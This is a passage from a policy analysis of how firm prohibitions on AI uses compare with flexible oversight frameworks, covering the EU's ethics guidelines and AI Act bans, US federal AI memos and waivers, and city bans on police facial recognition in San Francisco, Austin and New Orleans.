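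A leaked early draft of the EU's guidelines had a section called "Red Lines for the application of AI", which listed applications that "should not happen on EU-territory", according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence had changed that heading by the time it released its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) for public consultation. In that version, the group discussed "critical concerns raised by AI", acknowledged that its members disagreed about them, and warned that the list might be "shortened, edited, or updated". Metzinger (2019), in *AI at the service of society*, a set of slides for the European Parliament, wrote that there were "no non-negotiable Red Lines any more". The final guidelines followed on 8 April 2019 and referred to "concerns", and to "tensions" between principles that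 developers should weigh and document.

Citizen scoring is the clearest example. The December draft said that citizens "should never be subject to systematic scoring by government". The final text dropped that sentence and accepted scoring if it had a clear justification and was proportionate and fair. This is replacement in the strict sense, because an open standard took the place of a fixed prohibition in the draft.

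The final text still had one ground for stopping a project. If developers could find no ethically acceptable trade-off, they were not to proceed with the system in that form. But the organisation building the system would decide whether an acceptable trade-off existed.

Metzinger blamed the group's industry members. Klöver and Fanta counted 23 company representatives among the 52 members, including some from Google, IBM and Airbus, and 26 industry representatives when lobby groups were included. Only four members were ethics experts. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the lobby group DigitalEurope, had made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

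Metzinger and Pachl had lost the argument, so they aren't neutral witnesses. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, agreed with Metzinger, but had helped him write passages that the group rejected. Still, Metzinger's and Pachl's accounts match, and the surviving drafts confirm that the wording changed. The division was not simply between companies and everyone else. Bergmann worked for a company, and two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave unless the group cut its warnings about long-term risks such as conscious machines.

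In an op-ed excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the result a compromise "of which I am not proud" but also the best document of its kind in the world. He was harsher about the companies, accusing them in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) of "ethics washing" to put off real laws.

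### The defence that the guidelines were never meant to be law

Floridi, in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*, answered that the guidelines were a first step and would inform later legislation, for example on face recognition. He argued that legislating too early could stifle valuable innovation, whereas an ethical approach was more flexible and still demanding. He disclosed that Google, which also had a seat on the group, had funded some of his research. The December draft supports his main point, as it described itself as non-binding and as neither a substitute for regulation nor an attempt to deter it. Access Now's *Algorithmic accountability* also treated being voluntary as a problem for any ethics guidelines, but saw an advantage in basing the EU's guidelines on rights in its charter.

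This defence explains why the guidelines had no penalties, but not why they needed looser wording, since a voluntary list of red lines could have informed legislation just as well. One possible reason is that the group planned to let organisations formally endorse the guidelines. A company that publicly endorsed a list of forbidden uses would have been easier to hold to account than one that endorsed a list of concerns.

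Later events fit Floridi's view better than Metzinger's. In June 2019 the same group recommended banning mass-scale scoring of individuals, in policy recommendations that Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl had been jointly responsible for drafting. The companies may have gained some time, because the group had suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 to finish the guidelines, but they did not prevent a law, if that was their aim.

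The guidelines became more of a process. In July 2020 the group turned them into a self-assessment checklist for developers and users of AI, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*.

### From guidelines to law

The Commission also dropped a possible limit from its February 2020 white paper, its first move towards legislation. In a leaked draft, it considered banning face recognition in public places for three to five years, but in the published version it only called for a debate. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published by Tagesspiegel Background, two ethicists from the expert group complained that the Commission had not listened to its own experts.

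In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, which prohibited four practices. The European Parliament voted in June 2023 for a longer list, including a ban on live face recognition in public with no exceptions. National governments wanted exceptions for the police. The final deal contained eight prohibitions and gave the governments most of the exceptions they had asked for. The ban on live face recognition, the most contested item, ended up weaker than Parliament's version, but it remained a conditional limit rather than an open standard.

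The original eight took effect on 2 February 2025, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* records. They cover:

- manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques, if this materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm;
- exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, with the same conditions about behaviour and harm;
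- scoring people over time on their social behaviour or personality, if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, though police may use AI to support a human assessment based on verifiable facts;
- building face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV;
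- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, with exemptions for labelling lawfully acquired data and for some police work;
- live biometric identification by police in public places, outside three exceptions.

Randolph and Rotenberg described most of these as red lines. The ban on scraping fits that description best, since it has no exceptions and no test of harm. No official can approve a breach of any of the first seven, but several depend on phrases that somebody has to interpret, such as "significant harm". For example, a betting app that picks the moment when a player in deep poverty is most likely to keep playing might break the second prohibition, while a shop that used the same method to sell that person socks probably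 would not.

### Live face recognition by the police

The eighth prohibition resembles the street camera rule in which a judge can authorise a search for a named suspect. Suppose police want to use cameras at a railway station to find a man suspected of armed robbery. They have to go through several steps:

1. Their country must have passed a law allowing this use. Article 5 gives police no power of its own, and a country may allow all of the exceptions, some or none.
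2. The search must be strictly necessary for a permitted purpose. These are finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack; and locating suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Armed robbery is on the list and shoplifting is not.
3. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database.
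4. A judge, or an independent authority whose decisions are binding, must authorise the search and be satisfied that it is necessary and proportionate. The search must have limits on its time, place and targets.
5. The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, and may not take a decision that harms someone legally on the strength of a match alone. They must also notify two regulators of each use.

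In an emergency the police can start without authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data.

The terrorism exception is probably the loosest. Police could claim a "genuine and foreseeable" threat for the whole month of a big football tournament, and much would depend on how sceptical the judge was. The robbery exception leaves less room for argument because the law lists the crimes.

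The act's definition of real-time identification includes short delays, so police can't get around the ban by searching footage that is two minutes old. The act treats searching older footage, such as last week's, as "high-risk" rather than prohibited, and separately requires police to obtain authorisation. That requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but legislators have postponed it to December 2027. Until then, national law and data protection rules govern police searches of old footage. The ban also doesn't cover a supermarket that scans its customers' faces for its own purposes, which data protection law governs instead.

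### Military and national security uses

The act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence agency could therefore run face recognition in a city square without breaching Article 5, while police using the same cameras to find a robber would need a judge's approval. If the agency lent its system to the police to investigate ordinary crime, the act would apply to that use.

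This exclusion matters when comparing the law with the red lines that Metzinger and Bergmann proposed.

| Proposed red line | Published draft, December 2018 | Law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research on autonomous weapons | "Fundamental ethical concerns", and support for a common EU legal position | Outside the act if exclusively military |
| Citizen scoring | A transparent procedure and, ideally, a way to opt out | Banned if the resulting treatment is unrelated or disproportionate |
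| Automated identification by face recognition | "Strong concerns" where neither law nor core values clearly justify it | Live police use banned with exceptions; untargeted scraping banned |
| Covert AI | Developers should make sure people can know they are dealing with AI | A duty to inform people, since August 2026 |

Of the four deleted red lines, the AI Act restored the one on citizen scoring most firmly. Its ban covers private companies as well as public authorities, whereas the Commission's 2021 proposal had covered only public authorities. For covert AI, the Act imposes a duty to disclose, and it contains no ban on weapons.

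### Guidelines and penalties

Two days after the prohibitions took effect, the Commission published long, non-binding guidelines on how to interpret them. The guidelines draw some fine distinctions, which clarify the limits but also show companies how close to them they can get. A call centre may not use AI to infer its employees' emotions from their voices, but Article 5 does not stop it from doing the same to its customers, because they are not at work. Inferring an employee's mood from the wording of an email is also outside the prohibition, since text is not biometric data.

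Companies that break Article 5 face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms. The fines took effect in August 2025, six months after the prohibitions. Each country decides how far its public bodies can be fined, so a police force that breaks the rule on live recognition may risk less financially than a start-up that scrapes photographs.

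### The 2026 amendments

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" to simplify the AI Act. The resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also added two prohibitions. It came into force on 27 July and bans AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Companies had to stop these practices by 2 December 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

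Governments disagreed about using the omnibus for this. In comments to the Council of the European Union, which represents them, Ireland supported the new prohibitions. Finland did not defend the apps, but objected that the prohibitions would delay the rest of the package and make the rules less predictable.

The new prohibitions combine a fixed ban with a flexible standard. A supplier may not sell a "nudification" app, whose purpose is to undress people in photographs. A supplier of a general image generator breaks the law only if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. For example, the supplier would likely be breaking the law if anyone could get a forbidden image by misspelling a word and competitors' filters caught that trick, but probably not if the user had to retrain the model first. The legislators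 listed possible safeguards, including filters, refusal training and ways to report misuse, but what counts as adequate will change with the state of the art.

Users break the law only if they set out to make the forbidden material. The ban also exempts medical uses and, for child abuse material, police investigations and safety testing. Without the testing exemption, companies could not have checked whether their own filters worked.

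The omnibus also postponed most of the act's process requirements. Suppliers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, will have to manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. These duties were due to begin in August 2026 but will now begin in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when it decided that technical standards were ready. Parliament and the governments rejected that flexible mechanism and chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

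The explainer *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* concludes that nothing already in force was rolled back, which is true of the prohibitions but not of the duty on "AI literacy". Since February 2025, companies had been required to try to ensure that their staff had enough of it. They now only have to take measures to support its development, and need not guarantee any particular level. Legislators therefore loosened one process requirement, delayed many others and added prohibitions, which is the opposite of what one would expect if flexible processes were steadily displacing firm limits in European law.

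### What Article 5 has stopped

There is little evidence of what Article 5 has done. No fine for breaching it appears to have become public by early December 2026. The two newest prohibitions had applied for only a few days, too short a time to judge them by the absence of fines. For the original eight, part of the explanation is that some countries had nobody ready to enforce the act. Governments were supposed to designate authorities by August 2025. Almost a year later, the EU's legislators gave the "delayed establishment of national competent authorities" as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties. They did not say how many countries were late, and they left the prohibitions in force. People in those countries could still go to court or complain to a data protection regulator.

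Courts and regulators had already acted against several of the banned practices. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped the government from using SyRI, a system that combined personal data to flag possible welfare fraud, because it violated the right to privacy. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined a bank for using AI to analyse emotions in recorded customer calls. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined Clearview AI €30.5 million for building a face database by scraping the internet. All three decisions came before Article 5 applied, so they did not depend on it. Article 5 may make similar cases easier to win, since a regulator no longer has to weigh the company's interests against people's privacy.

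The same caution applies to sexualised images. Paul, Weiss noted that the Commission and British and Irish regulators had opened investigations over AI-generated images such as those from Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. But the new prohibition did not yet apply, so these investigations had to rely on other laws. X had restricted Grok's editing of photographs of real people in January 2026, after a public outcry and months before the ban became law. The prohibition should matter more for small nudification apps, which have less reputation to protect, though many of their operators may be hard to find.

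The ban on governments scoring every citizen's general conduct is the best example of a prohibition on something that nobody in Europe had seriously planned. The ban on emotion recognition at work, however, covers a product that companies were selling. It may have led employers to cancel purchases or suppliers to remove the feature in Europe without producing a case under Article 5, but no public register records such decisions.

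Live face recognition has continued under the exceptions. In July 2025, police in Frankfurt began using it around the main railway station to look for missing people, trafficking victims and suspected terrorists, subject to a judge's order. The prohibition may have kept them from searching for a wider range of suspects.

Hungary is a harder test of Article 5. In March 2025 its parliament made it easier to ban Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended a banned event. Attending is a minor offence that is not on the AI Act's list of serious crimes, so identifying marchers live would break Article 5, though comparing photographs some time afterwards might not. The Budapest march went ahead in June despite a police ban, and the police later said that they would not fine those who took part. There is no public evidence that Article 5 influenced that decision,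 and the enormous size of the crowd may have been enough to explain it.

### Whether the case refutes the replacement hypothesis

The European record contradicts a strong version of the hypothesis, that flexible frameworks permanently replace firm limits. The 2019 guidelines did not prevent the bans of 2024, and the expert group that wrote the guidelines recommended one of those bans. The record is compatible with a narrower claim, that voluntary frameworks tend to lose their limits when the organisations they address help to write them.

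One case can't establish that limits return only through legislation, and data protection regulators were already punishing some of these practices under more general rules. But legislation did make the new limits harder to remove. The Commission must regularly review the list in Article 5, but it can't delete an item without the agreement of Parliament and national governments.

But the pressures on the expert group also affected the legislature. It was firmest about practices that few governments or large companies wanted to defend, such as citizen scoring and nudification apps. National governments wanted live face recognition for their police, and they obtained exceptions. They also wanted to keep control of their armed forces, and the act does not ban autonomous weapons, the first red line on Metzinger and Bergmann's list.

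## US federal agencies: required safeguards, waivers and prohibited uses

The United States has no general statute like Article 5 of the AI Act, and federal agencies mostly follow AI rules that the White House sets and can change. Civilian agencies may use AI for almost any lawful purpose if they apply certain safeguards. From October 2024, national security agencies had similar safeguards but also a list of nine prohibited uses. The Trump administration replaced the civilian rules in April 2025, keeping most of their content, and rescinded the national security list in June 2026.

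### The civilian memos

*Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) known as M-24-10, gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to apply minimum practices to any AI that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it. An agency that couldn't meet the date could ask for one extension of up to a year. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, replaced M-24-10 on 3 April 2025 and gave agencies another 365 days.

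The 2025 memo applies its safeguards to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on, for example, someone's civil rights, health or access to public services. It presumes that 15 kinds of use are high-impact, including face matching by law enforcement, crime forecasting, medical diagnosis, screening of job applicants and detection of benefits fraud. For these, an agency must:

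1. test the system before deployment;
2. write an impact assessment;
3. monitor the system for harm;
4. train the people who operate it;
5. keep suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
6. offer affected people a timely human review and an appeal, when appropriate;
7. let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

Neither memo bans a particular use, but an agency must "safely discontinue" a high-impact system that lacks the minimum practices, so the safeguards are a conditional limit on use. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a specific system if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must put the reasons in writing, can't delegate the decision, and must report it to OMB within 30 days.

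The 2025 policies continued the earlier approach to waivers and the duty to stop, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* argued, although the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) said they "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction". They also weakened several checks in the approval process, so the Federation of American Scientists had reason to call the 2025 version a "more flexible, agency-driven model".

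| Question | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Who can decide that a listed use is not high-impact after all? | Only the chief AI officer, after a documented risk assessment | "An appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
| What if the benefits don't clearly outweigh the risks? | The agency should not use the system | An official signs to accept the risk |
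| What does the independent reviewer do? | Makes sure that the benefits outweigh the risks | Records concerns for the official who accepts the risk |
| Are pilots on real cases exempt? | No general exemption | Yes, if they are limited and the chief AI officer certifies them |
| Who can waive a safeguard? | The chief AI officer, in writing | The same |

The 2024 memo also required agencies to tell people when AI had produced a decision against them, and often to let them choose a human instead. The 2025 memo kept appeals but has no general requirement to offer a human alternative or notify people, and an appeal is less useful to someone who doesn't know that AI was involved.

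The 2024 memo had no list of banned uses, so these changes don't strictly replace one. They mainly change who decides. OMB now requires agencies to let trained officials accept risk at "the lowest appropriate level" and encourages agencies to choose officials who are accountable for the project's results. These officials know the work well but also tend to want the system.

### A benefits-fraud tool

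Suppose an agency that pays disability benefits buys software that scores every claim for signs of fraud. The agency plans to freeze payment on any claim scoring above 90 out of 100.

The official running the project first has to decide whether it is high-impact. Fraud detection is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact, and a score that freezes payments automatically is clearly a principal basis for the decision. If an investigator instead saw the score beside ten other pieces of evidence, the official could argue in a written note that the tool was not high-impact. Under the memo, human involvement doesn't settle the question, and the chief AI officer can overrule the official.

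The agency might then run a pilot in one state for three months. It could skip the minimum practices where they were not practicable, as long as the chief AI officer certified the pilot. It would have to let people opt out "when possible", but that may not be possible when the purpose is to catch fraud. The memo doesn't define "limited scale and duration", so an agency could run a long pilot and freeze many payments before the full rules applied.

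Before the national launch, staff test the tool on 100,000 old claims, 1,000 of which were fraudulent. It flags 2,000 claims, of which 800 were fraudulent. The other 1,200 came from honest people, so 60 percent of the freezes would be mistakes. The agency has to record this and plan how to reduce the harm, but the memo sets no maximum error rate.

A reviewer who did not help develop the tool then reads the impact assessment. She might write that nobody should freeze a disabled person's income on such weak evidence. The agency must file her comments and show them to the official who accepts the risk, but that official may still sign. Under the 2024 memo, she or her office would have had to make sure that the benefits outweighed the risks. This was also a matter of judgement, but she could have concluded that they did not.

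If the agency has too few staff to hear appeals after launching the tool, it can hire more, stop using the tool, or ask the chief AI officer for a waiver on the ground that hearing appeals would impede critical operations. The officer would have to recertify the waiver each year, and the agency would have to publish a summary of the waiver with its justification, unless a law or government-wide policy prevented publication.

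The duty to stop using an AI tool is clearest when a required safeguard is missing. For example, an agency must switch off a tool that has no appeals process unless it has a waiver. If every safeguard is in place, the agency must stop only if its own officials judge that "proper risk mitigation is not possible", even if the tool has a 60 percent error rate.

### Inventories and the April 2026 deadline

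Civilian agencies leave a much better public record than Google's internal reviewers do. Each agency must list its AI uses at least once a year and publish a version of the list. It must also publish a summary of every waiver and every decision that a listed use is not high-impact, or state that it has none. The Pentagon does not have to inventory individual uses, and the intelligence agencies are exempt from both the inventories and the minimum practices.

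The accuracy of the inventories depends on the agencies' own reporting. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, checked 20 inventories in 2023, before either memo was issued, and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. In July 2025 it reported that the uses listed by 11 agencies had almost doubled in a year, from 571 to 1,110. The increase shows how fast agencies were adopting AI, but the inventories list only current uses, so they don't show how many proposals agencies dropped because of an impact assessment.

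Since 3 April 2026, agencies should have switched off any high-impact system without the required safeguards or a waiver. The number of systems switched off would be the best measure of the rule's effect, but the 2025 memo doesn't require agencies to publish shutdowns or the reasons for them. Agencies do have to disclose the number of waivers, but this is harder to interpret because a low number could mean that they met the requirements, ran pilots, or classified their systems as less than high-impact.

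Whether the required safeguards apply to AI used in federal hiring depends on how an agency classifies the software. The 2025 memo presumes that AI used in hiring and pre-employment screening is high-impact. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, said AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside that category. The two positions are compatible if the software only supplies background and a person really makes the choice. But suppose the software ranks 400 applicants and a manager reads only the top 20. The manager makes every formal decision, yet the ranking is the main reason the other 380 were never considered. If the agency classifies that software as support, it needs no waiver because the minimum practices don't apply.

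### Nine prohibited uses in national security

The Biden administration took a firmer approach to AI in national security systems, which include most military and intelligence computing. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) banned agencies from using AI "with the intent or purpose to" do nine things. The last column of the table below gives the nearest wording in the memorandum that replaced the framework.

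| Prohibited in October 2024 | Qualifying words or exception | June 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling, targeting or tracking people for exercising their legal rights | Only if "based solely on" that exercise | No "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" |
| Suppressing free speech or the right to a lawyer | Only if done "unlawfully" | No use "to censor free speech"; nothing specific on lawyers |
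| Disadvantaging people because of race, sex, religion or similar traits | Only if done "unlawfully" | A general duty to respect the Constitution and civil liberties |
| Detecting a person's emotions | Allowed for "a lawful and justified reason", such as the health of consenting staff | Nothing specific |
| Inferring traits such as religion or political identity from biometric data | Only if "relying solely on" that data | Nothing specific |
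| Estimating civilian casualties before a strike | Allowed with rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff | Nothing specific |
| Deciding someone's immigration status | Covers only the "final determination" | Nothing specific |
| Circulating intelligence reports based solely on AI | Allowed with sufficient warnings to the reader | Nothing specific |
| Removing the human "in the loop" from nuclear decisions | Covers actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decision | Nothing specific |

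Some of these bans added little. An agency already may not suppress speech unlawfully, whatever tool it uses. The word "solely" also left a large loophole, because an agency that tracked a protester partly for attending a march and partly for an old arrest could say the march was not the only reason. The bans on casualty estimates and unlabelled intelligence reports were required safeguards phrased as prohibitions.

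The immigration and nuclear bans were stronger. An AI system could recommend refusing asylum but could not make the final decision. The nuclear ban covered actions critical to informing the president, so it was broader than the one in the Senate's draft 2027 defence act, which covers only the decision to launch.

The framework also required safeguards, much like the civilian ones, for "high-impact" uses such as labelling someone a suspected terrorist or identifying people in real time, from biometrics alone, for military or police action. It left autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Chief AI officers could waive the safeguards for up to a year at a time, after consulting civil liberties or other relevant officials. The framework gave nobody the power to waive the nine prohibitions, so they were fixed apart from their stated exceptions. Department heads could add prohibitions,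 but changes to the framework had to go through a committee of the National Security Council.

### The June 2026 rescission

The framework is almost certainly no longer in force. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". National Security Memorandum-25 was the Biden directive that ordered the framework. The new memorandum doesn't name the framework, but the framework was guidance for carrying out the old directive, so "associated guidance" should cover it.

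The new memorandum prohibits national security agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, "embed ideological bias", or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance. The ban on ideological bias is new, but the memorandum does not define the term. The ban on surveillance mostly requires agencies to follow the law and get permission, so it does not cover lawful tracking that the old list might have prohibited.

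The administration also ordered a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, and a classified annex, both due in early September. The policy does not appear to have become public by early December. Until it takes effect, there is a gap in the government-wide rules, because the civilian memo excludes national security systems and the framework that used to cover them is no longer in place. Departments may still have internal rules based on the old framework's list of banned uses, because the president told them to update their policies only after the new guidance arrived. The new policy is supposed to resemble the civilian memo where appropriate, and that memo has safeguards but no list of banned uses.

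This is one of the clearest cases of replacement after Google's. The administration replaced specific limits that were in force with a few general bans and an order to write a process. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House said that the Biden directive had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and made them dependent on single vendors. None of the nine bans concerned vendors, and keeping a person involved in nuclear decisions does not seem ideological. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accused the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. That is a little harsh, since the memorandum does make commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting them. But it leaves those officials to work out what protection requires, which the old list had at least partly settled.

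### What secrecy hides

The list of prohibited uses lasted about 19 months, and outsiders have little basis for judging whether it changed anything. Agencies had to send inventories of their high-impact uses to the president's national security adviser, not to the public, and a prohibited use would not have belonged in an inventory. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were supposed to publish their total number of waivers each year, but a total doesn't show which safeguard an agency waived or for what system. Because the bans depended on "intent or purpose", even someone who saw a system working might not have known whether it broke the rules.

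Insiders were more likely than outsiders to notice a breach. Agencies had to maintain channels for staff to report prohibited uses. Privacy and civil liberties officers had to report on their oversight at least once a year, publicly where classification allowed. But a person harmed by a breach could not sue under the framework because it created no enforceable rights.

The American strike on the girls' school in Minab shows how hard it can be to tell whether a prohibition was broken. The framework had not yet been rescinded when the war with Iran began in February 2026, and its ban on poorly supervised casualty estimates expressly covered "identifying the presence of noncombatants". The ban therefore applied to some of the analysis before a strike, unlike Directive 3000.09. If AI helped to estimate that no civilians were in the building, and no trained officer checked the estimate, that use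 of AI violated the ban. But the public record doesn't establish whether AI made such an estimate.

### A waivable ban at Homeland Security

The Department of Homeland Security's AI directive bars improper "systemic or large-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking of individuals". A revision that took effect in September 2026 left this wording almost unchanged but gave the department's chief AI officer the power to waive any requirement in the directive, including the prohibitions, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*.

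A waiver must be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told Wilkinson that any competent officer could write a justification that met this test. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said, "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." He pointed out that the waiver needs no review by the privacy or civil rights offices, requires no notice to Congress or the public, and never expires. By comparison, the president's June memorandum lets agencies keep a supplier that repeatedly violates its policies only with a waiver. That waiver can last at most one year, and the agency head must report it to the White House.

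The ban is still in the text, but it is no longer fixed, because the change lets one official lift it. Under the 2025 civilian memo, that official, the chief AI officer, is supposed to promote the adoption of AI as well as oversee its risks.

The ban may soon be tested. In September, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, part of the department, awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract for services that could be used to monitor a million people and identify potentially criminal behaviour before it happens. The agency told Wilkinson that it would assess whether any AI the contractor used was consistent with the directive. It could find that the monitoring is not "improper", change the project, or ask for a waiver.

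If the ban on mass surveillance were waived, the agency would probably still have to apply the civilian safeguards, because OMB presumes that forecasting crime and tracking people for law enforcement are high-impact. But the public might never learn of the waiver, because OMB's disclosure requirement covers waivers of its own minimum practices, and the ban is the department's rule.

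## Police facial recognition: bans, permits and company refusals

Homeland Security's waivable ban is too new to have much of a record, but American cities have been regulating police face recognition since 2019. Some ban it, some require police to get the council's approval before using a new surveillance tool, and some allow searches but limit what police may do with a match. These police forces do similar work with similar software, so their experience offers the closest available comparison of these kinds of rule.

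Most of the rules concern searches after a crime rather than live cameras. An officer submits a "probe" image, often a frame from a security video, and the software looks for similar faces among mugshots, driving licence photos or pictures scraped from the internet. It may return dozens of candidates, and a person decides whether any of them is the suspect.

### City bans and borrowed searches

San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police from using facial recognition, as Mehrotra reported in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* (2019). By May 2024, 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont had voted for a ban, according to a trade association's count reported in a Washington Post investigation (MacMillan 2024), but the movement had stalled. Biometric Update, a trade publication, counted roughly 18 city bans by the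 end of 2020 and five more in 2021, but none in 2022 or 2023.

San Francisco's police broke the ban at least five times. In 2020 and 2021, two officers asked other agencies to run searches for suspects in robberies, stabbings and an aggravated assault. None of the searches returned a match. The department told MacMillan that it had not authorised the requests and that they violated the ordinance. The city imposed no consequences on the department, which would not say whether it had disciplined the officers.

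Five may be an undercount. Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, said officers also sent "be on the lookout" flyers to neighbouring forces, which could run the photographs through their own software and send back a name. The department called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". But in a 2020 gun case, a regional intelligence centre sent San Francisco police a face recognition lead that they said they had not requested. A ban on requesting searches can't stop other agencies from volunteering results, and the centre's director said his analysts always pass on such leads.

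Austin's council tried to close this gap with a carefully drafted conditional limit. Its 2020 resolution prohibits city employees from using face recognition or "information obtained" from it unless the city manager approves an exception for an imminent threat. Austin officers still received the results of at least 13 searches from the police in Leander, a suburb, between May 2022 and January 2024, and had explicitly requested at least six of them. Some of the searches appeared to produce hits, and one Austin officer replied "That's him!" to an array of photographs of a man whom prosecutors later charged with aggravated assault.

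San Francisco's police must report every year on how they use surveillance technology, and they disclosed the five searches in one of these reports. Austin had a better-worded rule but no mechanism for detecting breaches, so the searches there came to light only because journalists obtained the emails through records requests and confidential sources.

The Markup (2021) examined 17 face recognition bans and reported that some police forces thought they could still use the technology. When Pittsburgh passed its ban in 2020, council member Ricky Burgess called it "window dressing" because the city's police could get results through the state of Pennsylvania.

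The bans still seem to have reduced use. Detroit, which is smaller than San Francisco or Austin and allows searches, recorded 115 requests in 2020 alone. Even if the true numbers in San Francisco and Austin were several times the known ones, they would probably be well below Detroit's.

Whether a ban covers newer sources of matches, such as federal apps and private businesses, depends on its wording. A Homeland Security document outlines plans to give local police the face recognition app that federal immigration agents use, according to *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026). A ban on use would cover an officer who opened the app, but a rule about what the city buys might not. Police in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's system matched his face, and civil liberties groups have joined his lawsuit, according to *Civil liberties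 groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (Burt, 2026). A ban only on police running searches probably would not cover a tip like the casino's, but Austin's ban probably would, because it prohibits using "information obtained" from the technology.

### New Orleans

New Orleans banned police facial recognition in 2020 and reversed the ban in July 2022 as homicides rose. Homicide reports over two years were 67 percent higher than over the previous two, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022), and the police superintendent said solving these crimes required technology. Virginia dropped its statewide ban on local police use the same month, a year after approving it.

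The New Orleans council's 2022 ordinance let police use face recognition in some investigations, under conditions, but still prohibited its use as a "surveillance tool". This turned the ban into a looser, conditional limit, which is not replacement in the strict sense.

The permitted searches achieved little at first. Between October 2022 and July 2023, police used the technology 13 times and got a possible identity in five cases, two of which were bad matches. None of the searches led to an arrest, according to Biometric Update.

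Meanwhile, police were relying far more on a system that the ordinance did not allow. Project NOLA, a private non-profit organisation, runs more than 5,000 cameras in the city, more than 200 of which can recognise faces. French (2025) reported that the cameras scanned passers-by, software compared them with a list of wanted people, and an app sent possible matches to police officers. This went on for two years and contributed to dozens of arrests. The people arrested were not told that face recognition had played a part, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties group. Because the alerts were secret, the official figure of 13 searches greatly understated how much the police used the technology.

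The cameras had a private operator, and the city's chief public defender told The Washington Post that the "guardrails" on police and prosecutors disappear when a private entity does the work (The Marshall Project, 2025). Supporters credited the cameras with contributing to a sharp drop in crime.

Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick concluded that the alerts probably violated the ordinance and suspended them in April 2025, shortly before the Post published its investigation. She still thought they were useful, and pointed to the search for ten escaped prisoners that May, when Project NOLA used facial recognition to track one of them. The state police and federal agencies, which the ordinance does not bind, kept receiving alerts, according to Biometric Update.

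Council members then proposed an ordinance that would have let the police and Project NOLA use live recognition under reporting and oversight rules. It would have come close to replacing the prohibition with those rules. After several postponements, its sponsor withdrew it in August 2025, and his spokesperson said it needed "further study on impacts", according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). In late 2025 the alerts were still suspended and the 2022 ordinance still applied.

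The police used live alerts for two years despite the limit. But when the practice was about to become public, the superintendent had a specific rule to comply with, and she stopped the system even though she wanted to keep it.

### Crime after the bans

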